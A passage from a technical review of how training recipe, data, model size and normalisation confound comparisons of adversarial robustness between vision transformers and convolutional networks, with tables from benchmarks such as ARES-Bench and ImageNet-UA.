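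Training every network with the same recipe does not isolate the effect of architecture either. ARES-Bench used one recipe for ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and ViT-B, which reached 56.8%, 57.3% and 49.7% accuracy under an L∞ attack at 4/255. The ViT's lower score may be partly due to the recipe, which was based on Swin's, since Singh and colleagues reached 54.7% with a ViT-B that had a convolutional stem. The ResNets in ARES-Bench were trained with a different optimiser and for 95 epochs instead of 300, so their lower scores are weak evidence about architecture.

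The training loss can favour a family too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ:

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

KL measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities, and β sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES helped CNNs and hybrids but made no difference on average to attention-based networks. A ConvNeXt-B with TRADES had the best overall result, and a CNN was also best on each of the six small datasets used for fine-tuning. None of the tests used patches, so they don't show how these networks would perform against patch attacks.

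In the same experiments, robustness under one test condition predicted robustness under another somewhat less well among CNNs than among the other two groups. The average rank correlation between pairs of conditions was 0.74 among CNNs, 0.82 among attention-based networks and 0.87 among hybrids.

Three versions of ConvNeXt-T, all with a patchified stem, give an idea of how much the training recipe matters for unseen attacks. L2 accuracy was 30.6% for Croce and Hein's version, 38.0% for Singh and colleagues' and 45.3% for Debenedetti and colleagues'. XCiT-S, trained with the same light recipe as the last of these, scored 46.2%, less than a point higher. The 15-point range among the ConvNeXt-T versions is larger than most of the gaps between families in these comparisons.

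### Viewpoints and generated images

L∞ training does not protect against every non-Lp change, and it lowers accuracy on unusual viewpoints. ARES-Bench includes ImageNet-V, a fixed set of views that an earlier attack found to mislead classifiers. The table shows percentage accuracy after normal and adversarial training.

| Network | Normal training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
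| ConvNeXt-S | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| ViT-S | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Swin-S | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Swin-B | 20.2 | 11.8 |

Adversarial training against Lp attacks lowers every network's accuracy on the unusual views. The two plain ViTs lose the least, but they start from low scores and still end below ConvNeXt and Swin networks of similar size. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B end 0.3 points apart. Part of the loss reflects lower clean accuracy, which fell from 83.8% to 77.1% for ConvNeXt-B, but that network's accuracy on the unusual views fell by over 40% in relative terms. The views are fixed, so the results do not show what an attacker could find by searching against each trained network.

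*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) moved further from Lp changes by generating new images instead of altering photographs. It used two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all L∞-trained. For each pair of networks, a search adjusted the input of an image generator until the two networks confidently gave the image different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 images, with ten judgements per image. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected it.

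On images designed to make two of the four networks disagree, the networks agreed with individual people in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. The majority choice of the other participants agreed with the individual's choice in 85.0% to 86.8%. The networks' average of about 50% follows from the design, because two networks that choose opposite labels cannot both agree with a person. The experiment could still have shown one family agreeing with people more often than the other, but it did not. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account, the two CNNs corresponded weakly with people, but the networks' training recipes differed, and ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule.

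Testing a network on images designed to make other networks disagree avoids that built-in limit. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more L∞-trained networks that had not been used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with people in 67.3% of cases, while people agreed with each other in 81.3%.

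## How have recipe, data and size been separated from architecture?

Researchers have only partly separated the effects of recipe, data and size from those of architecture. In Kaufmann and colleagues' best-matched pair, a ViT scores 3.5 points higher than a CNN on UA2, the average accuracy under eight optimised effects. Among CNNs, changing the augmentation, pretraining or size often shifts UA2 by four to eight points. The study with the best control for data pretrained both families on the same large datasets, but it covers only one kind of non-Lp attack, rotations and shifts.

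### Why a shared recipe is not neutral

Let R(a, r) be the accuracy of architecture a after training with recipe r. The effect of architecture under that recipe is

Δ(r) = R(ViT, r) − R(CNN, r)

If Δ is the same for every recipe, any shared recipe is enough to measure it. Otherwise, architecture and recipe interact, and architecture has no single effect.

*ResNet strikes back* (2021) measures this interaction for clean accuracy. The team tuned one recipe, A2, for ResNet-50 and another, T2, for DeiT-S, both with 300 epochs and the same batch size. They then trained each network with both recipes. The table gives the ImageNet results in per cent.

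| Recipe | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | DeiT-S minus ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.6 | −0.3 |
| T2, tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2 | 80.4 | +1.2 |

ResNet-50 looks slightly better if only A2 is used, but DeiT-S looks better if only T2 is used. When each network has its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, which differs from both of those results.

The team also trained ResNet-50 with A2 from 100 random seeds, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If the other three combinations vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Seed variation could then explain ResNet-50's lead of 0.3 points, but not DeiT-S's lead of 1.2 or the 1.5-point change in Δ between the recipes. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, DeiT-S leads with both recipes, by 0.2 and 1.3 points.

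Adversarial training can make the interaction much larger. When Bai and colleagues trained both networks with the ResNet's recipe, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had similar accuracy under an L∞ attack, at 32.3% and 31.9%. DeiT-S reached 40.3% with its own recipe, but ResNet-50 did not train reliably with the transformer's optimiser or augmentations. The effect of architecture is therefore about zero with the ResNet's recipe, eight points in DeiT-S's favour when each network has its own, and impossible to measure with the transformer's.

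Complete tables of this kind are rare for non-Lp attacks. The one for texture patches lacks a DeiT-S trained without CutMix, but the one from the viewpoint experiment by Ruan and colleagues is complete. In that experiment, ViT-B/16 always led ResNet-50, but the margin depended on the training. It was 20 points without extra training, 34 after training on random views and 24 after training on adversarial views.

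Even the direction of an interaction can depend on the measure used. In that experiment, training on adversarial views raised accuracy by 54 points for the ViT and 51 for the ResNet. But it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 12 for the ViT and 15 for the ResNet, whose accuracy started much closer to zero.

### One recipe, or the best for each?

Using one recipe for both families rules out differences in optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs, but it may leave one of the networks badly trained. *ResNet strikes back* applied several ResNet recipes to other networks without adjusting them. With a 600-epoch recipe, a ViT the size of DeiT-S reached 80.6% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 80.4%. With a 100-epoch recipe that trains on smaller images, the ViT was more than four points behind, at 73.8% against 78.1%.

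Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with DeiT's recipe and reached 78.8% clean accuracy, about a point less than the A2 recipe gives. The shared recipe therefore favored DeiT, yet a one-token patch fooled DeiT twice as often as it fooled ResNet-50. This makes poor training an unlikely explanation for DeiT's weakness to the patch. However, a recipe better suited to ResNet-50 might make it less robust to patches, because clean accuracy and patch robustness do not always rise together.

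Shao and colleagues tested public models as their designers had tuned them. This shows users what to expect from the models they can download, but it can't identify the cause of a difference between them, because the models also differ in data and size.

A stricter comparison tunes both networks with equal effort, but equal effort is hard to verify. For ResNet-50 with the A2 recipe, changing only the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 raised clean accuracy from 78.2% to 79.9%, a larger gain than DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 with the T2 recipe. A less careful search could easily have missed the better learning rate.

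The best recipe also depends on the test. The augmentations that made ResNet-50 most robust to texture patches were not the ones that worked best on random corruptions, and a recipe tuned on clean images may not be the best for either. Choosing the highest of many results overstates performance, though only slightly here, since the best of the 100 seeds was 0.26 points above the average.

### Matching size or clean accuracy

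Matching parameter counts rules out the simplest capacity explanation, that one model has more parameters. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 have similar parameter counts but differ more in compute and speed. According to *ResNet strikes back*, a ViT of this size uses 4.6 billion operations per image and processes 1,762 images a second, while ResNet-50 uses 4.1 billion and processes 2,537. Many studies also compare a smaller pair, DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, which are poorly matched even in parameters, with 5.7 million and 11.7 million respectively.

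Two networks with almost the same number of parameters can also differ in other ways that matter, such as token size. Enlarging a ViT's tokens from 16 to 32 pixels hardly changes its parameter count, but in tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ViTs with the larger tokens were much less robust to rotations and shifts.

Matching networks on clean accuracy addresses a different question, whether one network is more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest. But clean accuracy itself depends on architecture and training, so equalising it makes the networks unequal in some other way. To match DeiT-S after 300 epochs of training, Bai and colleagues had to use ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters. A test of normalisation layers also shows that networks with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly under attack.

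### Changing one component at a time

Changing one component of a network while keeping the rest fixed shows that component's effect in that particular network. For patch perturbations, the largest such effect comes from Gu and colleagues' test of weight standardisation and group normalisation in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Weight standardisation rescales each filter's weights to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Group normalisation rescales activations within groups of feature maps for each image separately, while the usual batch normalisation uses statistics from a whole batch of images. The supplement to their paper, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives results for all four combinations of using or omitting each technique.

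| Technique | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooled by one patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.4 | 35.9 |
| Weight standardisation | 93.6 | 51.3 |
| Group normalisation | 92.0 | 52.6 |
| Both | 93.8 | 71.1 |

Together the two techniques double the fooling rate, while clean accuracy changes by 0.4 points. Separately they raise the fooling rate by 15.4 and 16.7 points, and together by 35.2, so in this case their effects are roughly additive. Enlarging the input image changed the fooling rate by at most 6.3 points and in no consistent direction, so differences of a few points may be chance variation between training runs, but a 35-point change is too large for that. The test used one small network on small images, so the size of the effect on ImageNet is unknown.

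BiT, a family of large ResNets, uses both techniques and standard ViTs use neither, so Gu and colleagues warn against attributing a difference in robustness between ViT and BiT to architecture. The warning applies to the comparisons by Bhojanapalli and colleagues and by Pinto and colleagues, since both compared ViTs with BiT models. However, neither team tested patch attacks, and nobody has shown that normalisation matters as much for rotations or unusual photographs as it does for patches.

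Gu and colleagues list normalisation among the training techniques, but it could also count as architecture, because a normalisation layer is part of the network and ViTs have their own kind. If it counts as training, a fair comparison has to remove it as a confounder. Otherwise, ResNet-18 is several architectures, and CNNs have no single level of patch robustness. The first layer and the activation function, which also changed results after adversarial training, are similarly hard to classify.

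A component's effect can depend on what has already changed, as GELU's did in Croce and Hein's conversion of ResNet into ConvNeXt. Testing the same changes in a different order could therefore give different effects.

### Distillation and hybrids

Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained little robustness to random corruptions when distilled from DeiT-S, but it was trained with DeiT's recipe, which may have held it back. Distillation also reveals little about patch attacks. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on training images, but it can do that without matching how those outputs change when someone alters the image, which is what an attack exploits.

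Hybrids replace one part of a network with a part from the other family. Shao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 and a version that receives features from a ResNet instead of raw image patches. They list both models as having 87 million parameters and being pretrained on the same 14 million images. The hybrid had higher clean accuracy, 84.0% compared with 75.7%, but under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 its accuracy fell to 27.7%, compared with 39.8% for the plain ViT.

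Convolutions at the front therefore seem to have reduced this network's L∞ robustness somewhat, whereas a convolutional stem improved L2 robustness in Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. Even a well-matched hybrid can't isolate the effect of attention, because the swap changes both the early features and the input that attention receives.

### Augmentation under optimised effects

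Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raises its UA2 by 4.5 to 5 points in Kaufmann and colleagues' paper. The score rises from 1.6 to 6.1 in the main results and from 1.0 to 6.0 in a second list. The mismatch between 1.6 and 1.0 probably comes from a different checkpoint or setting, because the standard deviation of this ResNet-50's UA2 across attack seeds is only 0.1.

CutMix helps mainly against Elastic, where it adds 13.5 points, and Wood, where it adds 9.2. It adds only 0.2 under JPEG and 0.1 under Kaleidoscope. The adversarially trained ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-B comes mostly from JPEG and Kaleidoscope, so unequal use of CutMix is unlikely to explain it. However, a ResNet-50 without adversarial training has almost no accuracy under JPEG or Kaleidoscope, and CutMix might help more against them in a network that already has some resistance.

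It is less clear why CutMix helps at all. MoEx also reaches 6.0 without pasting anything. It swaps the mean and spread of internal features between two images and mixes their labels. MixUp reaches 4.8, while AugMix and DeepAugment, which do not mix labels, reach only 3.5 and 3.0. Perhaps training on mixed labels matters more than the pasted rectangles, but five augmentations on one network are weak evidence for that.

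Augmentation can also improve adversarially trained models. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training with PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals and similar patterns. UA2 rose from 37.3 to 45.1 for a wide ResNet trained at 4/255, and from 41.4 to 47.4 for one trained at 8/255. They did not test this combination on a ViT.

### Pretraining and size

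Kaufmann and colleagues compared the first and second versions of ConvNeXt at three sizes. The table gives UA2 in per cent.

| Parameters (millions) | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-V2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| 89 | 9.7 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| 198 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 8.5 |

Clean accuracy improves by only 0.9 to 1.5 points between the two versions, so most of the gain is specific to the attacks. ConvNeXt-V2 is pretrained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images. In *ConvNeXt V2*, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) found that this pretraining worked poorly with the original network, so they added a normalisation layer that makes feature maps compete. Pretraining and architecture therefore changed together, and the UA2 scores cannot separate their effects.

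Training length may also differ. According to a summary by the medical-imaging team Creatis-Myriad (2023), the design tests for ConvNeXt-V2 used 800 epochs of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning. The original ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs in total.

The benefit of a larger network depends on the model. Going from 89 to 198 million parameters adds 4.2 points to ConvNeXt-V2 but only 0.9 to the original ConvNeXt. Swin gains 1.0 point, from 15.2 for Swin-B to 16.2 for Swin-L, which is roughly twice as large. Size and pretraining seem to interact, so a single size correction for all models could be too large or too small.

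Kaufmann and colleagues report that larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks do better, with diminishing returns. However, average accuracy under the eight attacks rises by 3.1 points per doubling in size from 28.6 to 89 million parameters, and by 3.6 points per doubling from 89 to 198 million. The largest network, with about 660 million parameters, scores lower than the 198-million-parameter one. The paper's text gives its score as 19.1, but its accuracies under the eight attacks average 17.7, so 19.1 may be the 198-million-parameter network's score.

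Larger ViTs are not always more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well three sizes of DINOv2 spot defective products under L∞ attacks of 8/255, with the paper's own defence. The probability that a defective item got a higher anomaly score than a sound one was 76.2% for the smallest ViT, 68.0% for the middle one and 69.8% for the largest. The task and attack differ from those in ImageNet-UA, but the result is a reason not to assume that ViTs gain as much from size as ConvNeXt-V2 does.

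Extra data seems to matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where pretraining on the larger ImageNet barely changed ConvNeXt-V2's UA2. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained against L∞ attacks of 4/255 scored 37.3 with the original images, while another scored 51.5 with a generated set a thousand times as large. The two networks come from different teams, so other differences in their recipes may explain some of the 14-point gap.

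### How large is 3.5 points?

ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-B is smaller than the gain from CutMix, the gain from ConvNeXt-V2 at any of the three sizes, or either of the first two steps in ConvNeXt-V2's size. Most of those shifts were measured in networks without adversarial training, and they might be larger or smaller with it. But differences among adversarially trained CNNs can be even larger. With the same training limit of 4/255, ResNet-50 scores 7.9 and ConvNeXt-B scores 22.3, a gap four times as large as the one between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B.

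A gap of 3.5 points can still come from architecture. Most of these confounders drop out if both networks came from Singh and colleagues, but with networks from different teams, an unnoticed difference in augmentation or pretraining could produce the whole gap or hide a larger one. Changing only the strength of ResNet-50's training attack, from 4/255 to 8/255, raises its UA2 by 2.1 points.

### The same data for both families

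Bhojanapalli and colleagues come closest to separating data from architecture under a non-Lp attack, because their ViTs and ResNets were pretrained on the same datasets. Against rotations and shifts, the ViTs with 16-pixel tokens did about as well as comparable ResNets.

The amount of pretraining data also changed the effect of model size on performance on corrupted and unusual photographs. ViTs improved faster with size than ResNets after pretraining on 300 million images, but not after pretraining on 12.8 million. The result of comparing the two architectures may therefore depend on the data scale and model size used. The study did not test patches, warps or optimised weather.

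ImageNet-UA cannot fill that gap for its highest-scoring model, because DINOv2 has no CNN counterpart in the benchmark.

*DINOv3* (2025) offers a way to separate architecture from recipe, data and size. It describes ViTs and ConvNeXts that were all distilled from one teacher model with seven billion parameters. According to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), the teacher is itself a ViT, pretrained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images, and the ConvNeXt students have 29 to 198 million parameters. Some of the ViT students are similar in size to the ConvNeXts.

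It is unclear whether anyone has attacked both families outside the Lp setting. Recent attack studies still tend to use only DINOv2's ViTs. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* does so, and *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses a small DINOv2 ViT as its main network. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* uses the DINOv3 ConvNeXts, but to detect forged media, and does not compare them with ViT-based detectors.

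The experiment would need little new training. A researcher could freeze a ViT and a ConvNeXt of similar size and train the same simple classifier on the features of each. They could then attack both with a patch search and the ImageNet-UA effects, using a stronger optimiser than plain PGD.

The comparison would still be uneven because both the ConvNeXts and the ViTs learned from a transformer, which matches only the ViTs' architecture. A ConvNeXt's fragility might come from imitating its teacher poorly, and a weakness common to both students might come from the teacher. Training a second set of both students from a CNN teacher on the same images would cover all four combinations of teacher and student architecture, separating the teacher's influence from that of the student's architecture.
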